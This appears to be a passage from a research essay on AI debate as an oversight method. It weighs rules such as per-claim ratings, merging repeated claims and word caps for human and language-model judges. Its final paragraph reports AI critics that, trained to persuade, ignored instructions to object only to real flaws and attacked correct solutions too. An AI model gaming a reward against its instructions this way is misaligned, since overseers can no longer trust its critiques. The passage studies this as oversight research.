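Repeating a statement has much less effect on people who judged its truth when they first saw it. The bridge judge could therefore mark each claim true, false or unknown as soon as she hears it, and use those notes when she deliberates. If a debater repeats a claim an hour later, the judge can look up her first rating instead of relying on how familiar the claim feels.

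The evidence for this comes from lists of statements, not debates. Both Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues collected a verdict and a confidence rating before each debate, but only on the disputed question, and they had no comparison group that skipped this step.

An early rating could also make a mistake harder to correct. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, judges who were initially wrong switched to the right answer 62% of the time if they were not very confident, but only 33% of the time if they were highly confident. The confident judges may already have had stronger beliefs, so this doesn't show that writing down a verdict made them stubborn. It would still be sensible to let the judge revise her ratings and to encourage her to write "unknown" for claims about metal fatigue that she can't assess. The rule will do little for her if she can't assess most of the twenty claims.

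### Which rules suit people and which suit language models

Rating each claim separately is mainly a rule for people, because it works against a feeling of familiarity that language models may not have. Rating takes effort, so it goes well with a cap, although Carro and colleagues didn't test whether their word limit helped people.

Merging suits language models better. A program can sort hundreds of claims before the judge sees them, and in the news-report experiment by Metales and colleagues, removing apparent copies made two models much less likely to accept false claims. A person could use the same program, but would gain less if she already discounts obvious repetition. A language model with access to the inspection records could also check all twenty claims, which would make the random audit unnecessary. The model would still need a cap or some other limit if it tends to reward length,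 because checking whether claims are true doesn't stop their number from influencing the judge.

Having the opponent choose a claim should help either kind of judge, if she can settle the disputed point. People may need to be told explicitly that one serious flaw can be enough.

Penalties and probability scores are easiest to use with AI debaters in training, which can play thousands of debates and adjust to the average result. A person who debates once may not understand a logarithmic score, or may be too afraid of a large loss to say anything uncertain. AI debaters also seem to respond more to the score than to their instructions. The DeepMind researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, and told others to make the strongest case they could against the solver. Both kinds were rewarded for persuading the judge that the solver was wrong, and by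 the end of training they behaved the same way, attacking correct solutions as well as incorrect ones.
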